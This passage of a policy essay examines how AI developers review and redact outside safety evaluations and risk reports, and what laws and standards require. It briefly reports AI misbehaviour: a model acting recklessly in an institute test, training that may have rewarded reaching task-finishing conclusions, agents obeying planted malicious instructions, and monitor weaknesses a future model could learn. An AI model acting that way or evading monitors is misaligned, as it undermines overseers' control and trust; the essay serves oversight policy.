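Anthropic's information about training gave it another advantage, separate from any right over the text. The institute suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but it lacked the information it needed to test this. Anthropic could leave this question, the most important causal one, open by keeping its training records private, without changing any report.

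The institute also had a reputation to protect. It had allowed internet access, lacked monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened, and misconfigured some tasks so that the permitted route appeared closed. It admitted all this in August, but deliberately limited its October report to the model's alignment. An institute might prefer to emphasise the model's recklessness, while a developer might prefer to emphasise flaws in the test. Having two accounts lets readers compare what each emphasises, and the institute also arranged to give METR the transcripts for a third review.

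### Access without an obligation

A developer that dislikes an institute's reports can decline to submit its next model. In early September 2026, about a month after the incident report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release.

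Limits on access may explain the timing, which could otherwise look suspicious. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access. Earlier that summer, the government had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation. The institute also had access to Mythos 5.1 in time for its October report, with the cyber filters off and the full reasoning visible, so any break in cooperation was short.

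The episode still shows how little the institute could demand. It already held the transcripts it needed to publish a critical report on Mythos 5, but it had nothing to test for a pre-release report on Mythos 5.1. Like METR, the institute therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Evaluations without the developer's consent

These review arrangements don't apply when anyone can download the model. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It tested downloaded copies, so DeepSeek had no right to approve the findings, just as it had no right to approve METR's reports on its models.

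A company able to veto these findings would have had a strong reason to do so. The Center reported that the DeepSeek models lagged behind leading American ones in performance and security. Agents built on the most secure of the three DeepSeek models were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models tested to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

But the Center also lacked the information that made other evaluations useful, because DeepSeek did not answer questions about training or describe internal incidents. DeepSeek had already released the models, so the tests could not affect its decision to release them. It also had no formal chance to point out errors before publication, unless the Center sent it a courtesy draft.

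Although no developer reviewed the evaluation, it was not neutral. The Center belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which had an interest in DeepSeek doing badly, much as a developer has an interest in its own model doing well. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of America's lead over foreign AI. Other researchers could at least download the same models and run their own tests, which they could not do for the Opus 4 snapshot or the confidential versions that Apollo and the British institute had seen.

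## The reasons given for redactions and how they are tested

A developer that redacts a safety report usually gives one of three reasons: the information could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard, help a competitor, or help someone break into the company's systems. Developers can give these reasons for redacting an outsider's report or their own. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own risk reports, because Anthropic marked the redactions and asked METR to judge them.

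Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives two grounds for redaction. Anthropic removed text that would "directly increase misuse-related risk", and it removed commercial secrets when it judged that the public would not gain enough from them to justify publication. Only the commercial ground commits the company to weighing the public benefit. A company using this wording could avoid that step by describing a commercial secret as a misuse risk, so it matters whether each redaction is labeled correctly.

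### Hazardous detail

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, some about specific steps in making them. It did not publish a sample question. A detailed question with its answer could correct a mistake that was holding an attacker back, which is a good reason to keep most of this material secret.

But without sample questions, the score is hard to interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that readers cannot tell whether the questions require recalling facts or reasoning and planning. A model that recalls textbook facts is much less alarming than one that can plan a project.

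Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI has done. An invented example might read: "A culture of [organism] stops growing after [step]. Which of these four changes would fix it?" This would show readers that the test uses multiple-choice troubleshooting questions without revealing the organism or the step to an attacker.

Developers have another reason to keep test questions private. If a future model trains on published questions, it may answer them from memory, and its score will be a poor measure of its ability. Publishing one of 33 questions would do little damage of this kind.

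### Trade secrets and commercial sensitivity

Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4.6 relied partly on the model's similarity to Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without finding signs of dangerous goals. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that the two models differed "to a moderate degree in several ways". It redacted further details to protect intellectual property.

A competitor might have used those details to learn which training changes had worked, and copied them without paying for the failed experiments. But readers need the same details to judge whether "moderate" is a fair description and whether METR was right to doubt the comparison.

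Commercial sensitivity covers more than trade secrets. A customer's complaint about a model contains no invention a competitor could copy, but publishing it could still reduce the company's sales. Publishing almost any embarrassing fact could do the same, so this is the easiest reason for redaction to apply too broadly.

### Security

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to its model weights. It described this control in the Opus 4.6 report but redacted some details for "public safety considerations". The missing text might have helped a thief find a weak point in the procedure. Without it, readers know that the control exists but not whether it has serious gaps.

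Anthropic published much other information about its defences, including a list of ten security controls. It admitted that the programme was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. It also disclosed that, for more than 90 per cent of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10 per cent of Claude's code edits and commands. This information would also interest an attacker, so Anthropic evidently did not treat every weakness as a secret.

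Anthropic was more cautious in its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it described some weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. One danger is that a future model could learn from its training data what the monitors miss. This is a good reason to keep the text off the open web, but a weaker reason to withhold it from outside researchers, who could read it under an NDA.

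### Details that nobody redacted

Developers leave much out of their safety reports without labelling the omissions. Reed and colleagues used STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know to interpret chemical and biological tests, to examine how three developers reported such tests in spring 2025. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Of 23 criteria, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met in part, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or a concrete statement of what results would have disproved the developer's conclusion.

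Some of the other gaps made results look less worrying. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published research, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The expert scores were already public, so omitting them did not keep information from attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both included the expert score for the virology test that all three companies used, which makes a safety reason for the omission even less plausible.

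In the o3 report, OpenAI disclosed that it had used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, but did not say how this choice might have affected the result. On this version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

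SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI was probably not hiding anything. Reed and colleagues likewise describe many of the gaps as easy to fix. A developer could fill some of them by copying basic facts, such as the number of questions, from the paper that introduced the test.

An omission can do more damage than a redaction, because readers do not know that anything is missing. In the part of its February 2026 risk report on automated research, Anthropic marked no redactions for METR to assess. But METR found that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the full results of its staff survey. METR discovered from this evidence that Anthropic had miscounted one employee's answer. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the evidence.

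### METR's four questions

Anthropic asks everyone who reviews its unredacted risk reports to comment on the redactions. For the 2025 pilot report, METR answered four questions, apparently at Anthropic's request, and it used the same four in 2026:

- Scope: what kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Justification: does METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public?
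- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: do any redactions bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic removed details from the 2025 report about how it filtered training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR described the cuts as relatively small and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be fairly confident that nothing else had been cut. METR agreed with the stated reasons and thought the balance was reasonable.

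The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions:

| Subject | What the public text says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model probably makes too many mistakes to hide its goals across many tests | Intellectual property |
| Training data | Automatic filters check much, but not all, of the data | Intellectual property |
| Other AI developers | Claude could also sabotage research at other companies that use it | Intellectual property |
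| Differences from Opus 4.5 | The models differ to a moderate degree | Intellectual property |
| Access to model weights | A second employee must approve requests | Public safety |

METR accepted the four intellectual property labels overall, but noted that one of the passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It did not say which one. The passage about other AI developers seems the most likely, because it may concern customers rather than inventions.

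METR would have changed the remaining label to "public safety and operational security reasons". With the original label, a reader might think that Anthropic had removed something about weapons. The longer label would have shown that the company was also protecting its own systems.

On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. In its footnotes, Anthropic says only that it redacted "some content", so readers cannot tell whether it published that part, or even how long each cut was.

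METR was less precise about whether the redactions were material. It wrote that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions, but it did not address each passage separately. This matters most for the passage on reliability, which supported Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals. METR agreed with Anthropic's three other key claims but marked its agreement with this one as "uncertain". Since METR was still uncertain after reading the redacted passage, the passage presumably did not contain strong evidence for the claim.

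The materiality question is also worded too narrowly, because it covers only redactions that bear on a disagreement. A redacted fact can matter just as much when it is the reason an evaluator agrees with the company. METR recognised this in 2025, when it said that some redacted information supporting its agreement with Anthropic was material.

METR can answer the four questions only about redactions it reviews. In 2026, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included the extra information it had given METR in private correspondence. Anthropic also redacted a whole appendix from its February 2026 risk report and left the appendix's title out of the table of contents, so readers do not know what the appendix is about. METR's review of that report covered only the section on automated research and did not assess the missing appendix.

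### A secret figure and its substitutes

The material redactions in 2025 included an estimate of effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach a model's performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It rises when the developer uses more computation or finds more efficient training methods.

Suppose a company trained its new model with twice as much computation as the previous one, using methods that were three times as efficient. Effective compute would have grown sixfold. A competitor might estimate the doubling from the number of chips the company had bought. If the company published the sixfold figure, the competitor could divide it by two and learn how much the company's methods had improved.

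Safety reviewers also need the figure to judge Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to be very dangerous. Anthropic based this argument partly on the model not being dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. The argument is more plausible if the increase in effective compute was modest than if it was huge.

Anthropic planned to redact the estimate, and METR recommended that it at least summarise what it was removing. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate with METR, but did not publish the figure. METR thought the redaction was appropriate, because the information would plausibly have helped competitors. It also said the redaction was material, because the information had affected its assessment.

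These judgements are compatible, since a fact can be both important to readers and too damaging to publish. But METR also wrote that disclosing any of the redacted information would have a "marginal or negative" benefit for transparency or safety. That is hard to reconcile with calling some of it material, unless readers take METR's word in place of the evidence. A reader who did not trust METR would have gained a lot from seeing the figure.

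METR could not directly verify the figure either, even after Anthropic told it more about how it made the estimate. Anthropic at first shared only a little, but later explained how it had estimated the gains in efficiency, and whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test matched projections from early in one stage of training. Readers therefore know that METR found the figure consistent with its own view of Opus 4, but not whether the estimate was correct.

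A developer that wants to keep such a figure secret has several ways to tell readers something about it:

| Substitute | Invented example | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "The increase was moderate." | What the company means by "moderate" |
| Range | "The increase was less than fivefold." | How close it came to fivefold |
| Outsider's attestation | "An evaluator has seen our estimate and agrees with our conclusion." | How well the evaluator could check the estimate |

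A summary protects the secret well, but it contains the company's own judgement, which may itself be disputed, as with METR's doubts about the similarity of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

A range is more useful if the company chooses it to answer a specific question. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic wrote that the report's conclusions might no longer apply to a new model if the gains from its initial training were equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. If Anthropic said that a later model's gains were "less than fivefold", readers would know that they were below this threshold, and competitors would learn little. Competitors would learn about as little from "between three and ten", but readers would not know whether the report still applied.

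An attestation depends on what the outsider saw and could check. In the Frontier Risk Report's redaction summary statement, METR gave a general attestation that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the report. For biological tests, STREAM can also allow an attestation in place of sensitive details, but only if the developer says it is withholding them because they are sensitive. This condition prevents a company from using a vague endorsement to excuse details it forgot to include.

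Companies can also wait to publish the details of a security weakness until they have fixed it, when describing it is much less dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its platforms for outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic published the details in its August 2026 report, after it had closed the gap. Delay works less well for trade secrets, which can stay valuable for years, and for dangerous biological knowledge, which the company cannot make harmless.

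### How a company could stretch a ground

The imaginary company Larch, whose agent monitoring was off for nine days before anyone noticed, could redact the outage from its own risk report for "security reasons". The label would sound plausible, since the outage was a security problem, but the real reason might be that the outage was humiliating.

An outsider who had read both versions could test whether security explains the redaction in several ways. If Larch had already repaired the fault, attackers would gain little from reading about it. If Larch had published its monitoring record in an earlier year without outages, it evidently did not think such records were dangerous in themselves. And if Larch also refused to publish the sentence "our monitoring failed for more than a week", which gives no technical detail, security would be a poor explanation.

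The outsider could also check whether most of the cuts in Larch's reports made the company look better. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a description of a security weakness usually both embarrasses the company and helps attackers. A fairer test would compare passages with similar technical detail. If Larch published the design of a monitor that worked but redacted the equally detailed design of a failed one it no longer used, it would be fairly clear that the redaction was meant to protect the company's image.

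In an unusual version of this check, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft of its August 2026 report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model's review was largely favourable, but it included a criticism that Anthropic had completely redacted one incident. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and Anthropic could have published a more abstract account of it.

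Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, according to The Next Web. It added that two of the review's other criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail had there been more time. But it did not publish an abstract account of the incident. The public therefore knows that at least one reader of the full evidence thought the cut went too far, but can't judge whether that reader was right. The reviewer was also a Claude model judging a report about Claude models, and its review took only 24 minutes.

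The same report contains strong evidence that Anthropic does not simply redact whatever is embarrassing. Anthropic disclosed that roughly 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered contractor platforms and had generated about 133 million exchanges there, and that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. It also raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It could have cited security as a reason to redact much of this.

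The stated grounds for redaction can also become broader over time. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview used nearly the same sentence about redactions as the Opus 4.6 report, but changed "directly increase" misuse risk to "increase". This may have been a routine edit, and there is no public sign that Anthropic relied on the difference. Read literally, though, the new wording would allow the company to redact facts that help an attacker only indirectly, which could arguably include most facts in a safety report.

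A company can also treat a whole category of document as confidential without showing that publishing any particular fact would cause harm, as OpenAI did with everything in its gpt-oss draft. This kind of rule is the hardest to test, because METR's questions about justification and balance depend on the company having given a reason for removing the specific information.

### Why confidentiality can make reports better

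The best argument for redactions is that companies show outsiders much more when they can keep it confidential. For the 2025 pilot review, Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. It also let METR contact employees privately to check the company's answers and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

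METR considered publication review a reasonable condition, given how sensitive this material was. The access also led Anthropic to correct its account of training pressure on the models' reasoning. That correction helped readers even though they never saw the private answers.

Anthropic kept its effective-compute figure secret but showed it to METR, which could discuss it with Anthropic. If Anthropic had been obliged to publish everything it showed METR, it probably would not have shown the figure to any outsider.

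This argument justifies redacting information that would do real damage, but not leaving a redaction unexplained or removing a whole incident when a general description would be safe. The argument also depends on the outside reviewer being able to check what it sees. METR had hoped to interview several employees for the pilot review but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and Anthropic's answers.

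Confidential access also limits how many people can find mistakes. Reed and colleagues argue that a wider group of reviewers could greatly improve evaluation, because the science is still young and testers sometimes work under severe time pressure before a release. SecureBio could show that o3 had improved on o1 because it ran its own test on both models. A researcher who doubts Anthropic's effective-compute estimate has no comparable way to check it.

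## What readers are told about the review, and what rules require

An evaluator that cannot publish a piece of evidence can still tell readers that the developer had it removed. A full disclosure would state:

- that the developer reviewed the text before publication;
- what power it held over the text;
- whether it used that power;
- how many changes it obtained;
- the ground for each change;
- whether any change was material to the conclusions;
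- where in the text each cut falls;
- who holds the unredacted text.

Readers need several of these items together. The statement "The developer made no redactions" is good evidence of tolerance if the company could have vetoed the report, but very weak evidence if it could only comment on a courtesy draft. One cut that removes a risk estimate may also reduce readers' understanding more than forty cuts that protect people's names. The last item lets somebody check the others later.

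The table shows how seven METR publications and one government report score against this list. "Partly" means the information is vague, incomplete or published outside the report. A dash means the company made no redactions, so there was nothing further to disclose.

| Publication | Review | Power | Used | Number | Grounds | Material | Location | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
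| METR on gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| METR (2025) on Anthropic's pilot report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| METR (2026) on the Opus 4.6 report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| METR (2026) on automated research, May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
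| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| UK institute on Mythos 5, October 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

METR described the developer's power in all seven of its publications. Its GPT-5 report noted that OpenAI's approval requirement applied to no other report on METR's website, so readers in August 2025 could see that the arrangement was unusual. The GPT-5 row also includes partial credit for the list of redactions that Sato posted on LessWrong, which most readers of the report would not have seen.

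METR gave the most detail about the reviews that had the least to disclose. The gpt-oss and Opus 4.6 reviews each had one notable change, and METR explained both. Four companies removed details from the Frontier Risk Report, but METR did not say how many or on what grounds. It could have published a pooled tally, such as "the companies removed 23 facts, 14 of them as trade secrets and 9 for security" (the numbers are invented). This would not have identified any company or revealed any of the removed facts.

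The government report scores lowest, possibly because Anthropic never reviewed it. If so, the institute could have raised the score considerably by adding one sentence saying that no developer had read or approved the text. The report gets partial credit for marking cuts in its excerpts and for explaining who could analyse the unredacted transcripts.

The score measures only how well readers can judge the arrangement for themselves, so a high score does not mean that the evaluator was independent. The gpt-oss post scores well although OpenAI had to approve all of it, and the Frontier Risk Report scores lower although no company could block it.

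METR's newer statements, such as the one that opens the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, are better. A disclosure can be specific even when there are many redactions. METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic had many more of them, and METR wrote that a table and notes in the text described every redaction important to its conclusions.

### Rewriting a bare note

The simplest disclosure would be a single sentence: "The developer reviewed this report before publication." It tells readers nothing about the developer's power or the result of the review. A full note on gpt-oss, using the facts that METR published, might read:

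> OpenAI reviewed this post before publication because our nondisclosure agreement required its approval. We made one material edit at OpenAI's request. In the section on OpenAI's follow-up, we had compared its published paper with an earlier draft while discussing our request for clear criteria for "High" capability. We removed the comparison because OpenAI considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. Our conclusions and takeaways did not change. We also made [number] minor edits, for [grounds]. [Holder] keeps the version we submitted.

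The square brackets mark facts that METR did not publish. METR could have written "no" before "minor edits" if there were none.

A reader of the longer note knows which passage to treat with caution and can ask OpenAI whether the paper dropped a criterion that was in the draft.

Everything in the note except the blanks comes from a post that OpenAI approved, so even a company with the power to block a whole report can accept a fairly detailed account of its own edits. But METR put most of these details in a footnote, which a hurried reader could miss. The redaction summary statements at the top of its later reports are easier to find.

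### What "no conclusions changed" leaves out

In notes on its OpenAI reports, METR assures readers that the company's review did not change METR's conclusions. This claim is specific enough that a leaked draft could disprove it, so METR would risk its reputation by making it falsely. But readers may take it to mean that the review removed nothing important.

The gpt-oss footnote shows why that would be a mistake, since METR reported both a material edit and unchanged conclusions there. An edit can remove the evidence for a conclusion without changing the conclusion. Suppose an evaluator wrote that the monitoring at Larch, the imaginary company, was unreliable because it had failed for nine days without anyone noticing. If Larch removed everything after "unreliable", the conclusion would be the same, but readers could not check it.

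In November, Anthropic similarly redacted most of METR's most informative evidence. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers given only an assurance about the conclusions would not have known how much they were relying on that judgement.

The assurance also depends on which draft the evaluator uses for comparison. Anthropic saw a draft of the Opus 4.6 critique a week before the formal publication review began. After such an informal exchange, an evaluator could soften a conclusion and later say truthfully that the publication review had changed nothing. The evaluator could prevent this by comparing the published text with the first draft the company saw, and separating changes made because of new evidence from changes made for confidentiality.

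Even that comparison would miss anything the evaluator left out because it expected the company to object. Two evaluators might each find ten problems at Larch and expect the company to object to the same two. One leaves those two out of its draft, and Larch requests no changes. The other includes all ten, and Larch removes the same two. Readers get the same eight problems from both, but only the second evaluator has to disclose redactions, so the one that censored itself looks more independent.

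Evaluators rarely disclose this kind of omission, but METR said it had left some weak and marginal criticisms out of the Frontier Risk Report. A count of the companies' requests would not include such omissions. An evaluator could make its omissions easier to check by listing its findings before drafting, then recording why it left any out.

Another weakness is that the assurance comes from an organisation that has signed an agreement with the company. If that agreement is confidential, the company would more readily let the evaluator describe a harmless review than a damaging one. METR's recent terms with Anthropic give it the right to disclose redactions, which reduces this risk.

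Without such a right, readers may have to check whether an assurance is missing. METR gave a similar assurance in all four reports that OpenAI had to approve, so a fifth report without one would look suspicious. A missing assurance is informative only if the evaluator includes the assurance whenever it is true and readers know this.

A company can also keep information out of a report without redacting anything. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But the investigation mostly covered one week in July. It did not cover the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for information during the November study. An evaluator cannot list redactions from documents it never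 received, so it should also report important limits on scope and access, as METR did at the start of its Hugging Face post.

### What a second copy would add

If a regulator held the unredacted report on Larch, it could check the disclosure against the original, including whether Larch had really removed a trade secret and whether the evaluator was right to call the cut immaterial. It could also act on what it read, for example by asking Larch to prove that its monitoring now worked. Larch would have less reason to remove an embarrassing passage, because the regulator would read it anyway.

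Even if nobody read the deposited copy immediately, a company would be less likely to give a false reason for a redaction, because an investigator might compare the copy with the published report after an accident. Without a deposited copy, officials would have to demand the original from the company or the evaluator, for example through the subpoena Mowshowitz suggested.

A second evaluator could judge whether the first had interpreted the evidence sensibly, which many regulators could not do. The METR staff who worked on the November study did not all agree that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Another research group with the same evidence might have reached a different estimate, and could have told the public so without publishing the evidence.

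Even an unredacted copy of the final report would not show what the evaluator had left out in anticipation of the developer's review. To find those omissions, the second reader would need the first draft, the evaluator's list of findings and preferably the underlying evidence. The evaluator could deposit the draft before sending it to the developer, so that nobody could change it afterwards.

Each extra copy of an unredacted report must also be protected. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believed they accessed no sensitive information in either incident. A regulator that collected unredacted reports on every leading developer would be a much more attractive target.

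Cotra gives a broader reason not to rely on a few privileged readers. She argues that verification and auditing are premature because the science of loss-of-control risk is still so young. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A regulator with both versions of a report could check whether a redaction was honest, but might be no better than anyone else at interpreting the redacted evidence.

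### What the law requires

Most existing rules apply to the developer's own documents. A company's power over an outsider's report still comes mainly from the contract between them.

| Rule | Whose text it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's | Signed in December 2025, with duties starting on 1 January 2027 |
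| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Mainly the developer's, with some provisions on evaluators' findings | Voluntary; the EU has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties since 2 August 2026 |
| AEF-1 | The evaluator's | Voluntary |

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts something must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

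California's SB 53 does not let a developer redact a passage merely because it is commercially sensitive or embarrassing. In the Opus 4.6 risk report, METR found that one of the passages labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. In a document covered by SB 53, a developer would have to show that such a passage contained a trade secret or met another ground for redaction. This might not be hard, since trade secret law can protect customer information and business plans as well as inventions.

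The Act does not require a developer to count its redactions, say whether they were material, or deposit the original with anyone else. The developer itself keeps the unredacted information. An investigator could ask for it later, but readers have no independent assurance that the public description is accurate.

SB 53 covers outside evaluations in much less detail. A large developer must summarise in its transparency report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI could presumably do this by naming METR and describing its tests, without mentioning that it had approved METR's text. The duty to describe redactions applies to a developer's own documents, so it would not cover changes OpenAI made to a report that METR published on its own website.

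Another gap arises because redacting a report is treated differently from summarizing it. If OpenAI included an evaluator's full report in its transparency report with two paragraphs blacked out, it would probably have to explain the cuts. Replacing the report with a two-sentence summary would omit far more without showing readers any redactions.

The Act offers some protection by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If a company blocked an alarming report and then announced that "independent experts tested the model before release", the attorney general might argue that the announcement was misleading. But the Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the attorney general would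 first have to learn about the blocked report.

The version of New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) that the legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer to publish its safety protocol with "appropriate redactions" and to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The state's attorney general could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of the text with wording close to California's, including similar grounds for redaction, a duty to describe redactions and a five-year retention period.

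The New York law will change little for readers of outside evaluations in January 2027. It regulates how a developer redacts its own safety documents, but it does not give an evaluator the right to publish a finding, nor does it require a developer to reveal that it vetoed one.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice gives them one way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has declined. The code's safety and security chapter addresses outside evaluation more directly than either American law does.

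Before putting a new model on the European market, a signatory normally must arrange independent external evaluation. It can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The signatory must then give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, without redactions except any that national security law requires.

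The AI Office therefore holds an unredacted copy, which in California stays with the developer. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory can leave out sensitive commercial information and material that would weaken its safeguards. The exception for commercial information is broader than California's protection for trade secrets, and the chapter does not require signatories to describe each cut, as California requires of developers.

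In the Model Report, signatories must also include or link to any available reports from external evaluators. Including a report does not imply that the signatory endorses it. When they include or link to a report, signatories must leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. On its face, that requirement conflicts with an agreement that lets a developer veto an evaluator's report.

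But the same provision leaves existing confidentiality obligations in place, including those in a nondisclosure agreement, so a developer could argue that the contract limits the evaluator's control over its findings. The AI Office might also receive only a link to the evaluator's public report, after the developer had redacted it. The Office would then lack the full findings of the outsider who was supposed to check the company's own unredacted account.

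The chapter sets a clearer limit for models already on the market. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to these models for research, and must not take legal action against them for good-faith testing or for publishing what they find. The evaluators have to follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company cannot use it to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days. The company can delay longer if, for example, publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

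A 30-day limit would stop a company from suppressing an ordinary finding indefinitely. It would still allow a long delay by current standards, since OpenAI took at most five days to review METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The limit applies to research on released models, so it would not help an evaluator whose only evidence came from an early snapshot or from confidential records of incidents inside the company.

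### Voluntary standards and promises

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations, so it covers the relationship between developer and evaluator, which the American statutes mostly ignore. An evaluator can use it to refuse unacceptable terms, but a developer that rejects it can look for a less demanding evaluator. METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol explains OpenAI's powers in detail without citing AEF-1.

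Developers could make the standard much stronger by writing it into their contracts with evaluators, who could then treat an attempt to suppress a conclusion as a breach. Governments or customers could have a similar effect by giving weight only to evaluations that meet the standard.

Other guidance deals more with test methods than with the developer's review. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain which risks or opportunities they are testing and what kind of user they have in mind. According to AISI's summary, the guidance argues for maximum transparency, with "selective disclosure" for material such as dangerous biological datasets and methods of defeating safeguards. The stated reasons for withholding this material are to prevent misuse and to keep test questions out of training data. Protecting a company's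 competitive position is a different reason, and readers would benefit from knowing which one applied.

These standards also need to cover evaluators who work inside companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, which makes clear reporting terms more urgent.

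Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, made a political promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise by hiring an auditor who reported only to its board. Anthropic went further by saying that METR would publish its results, but that commitment does not bind the other signatories.

### METR's proposal for incident investigations

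The Hugging Face hack raised the question of what outsiders should publish after something has gone wrong, which ordinary evaluation contracts had not addressed. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal that no company has to follow. It covers what questions investigations of such incidents should answer, what access they might require and how outside investigators should share their findings.

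METR wanted independent researchers to lead the most serious investigations, or at least to review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower initial investigations could give the public and others basic facts sooner.

Publishing in stages could reduce disputes over redactions. An investigator could quickly report which models were involved, which safeguards were active and what the agents did. The cause would take longer to establish and might involve confidential training data, but a dispute over those details need not delay the basic account. But a company might cooperate with the first stage and refuse the second, leaving the public without an explanation of the incident.

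The August investigation tested only part of what METR had proposed. Outsiders published a detailed account about six weeks after the hack, which would have been much harder if they had waited to answer every question. But METR had also proposed examining whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes of the misbehaviour, and the August report did not cover OpenAI's planned remediation. Readers got useful facts about the incident but no independent judgement of whether OpenAI was doing enough to prevent another one.

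### Objections to stricter disclosure

Even describing a redaction can reveal a secret. If a note described a company's redaction as "the number of chips used in the second stage of training", a competitor would learn that there was a second stage. METR had this problem in its November study. The evaluator can usually avoid it with a broader description, such as "a figure about training". California's law allows this, since it requires a description only as far as the reason for secrecy permits.

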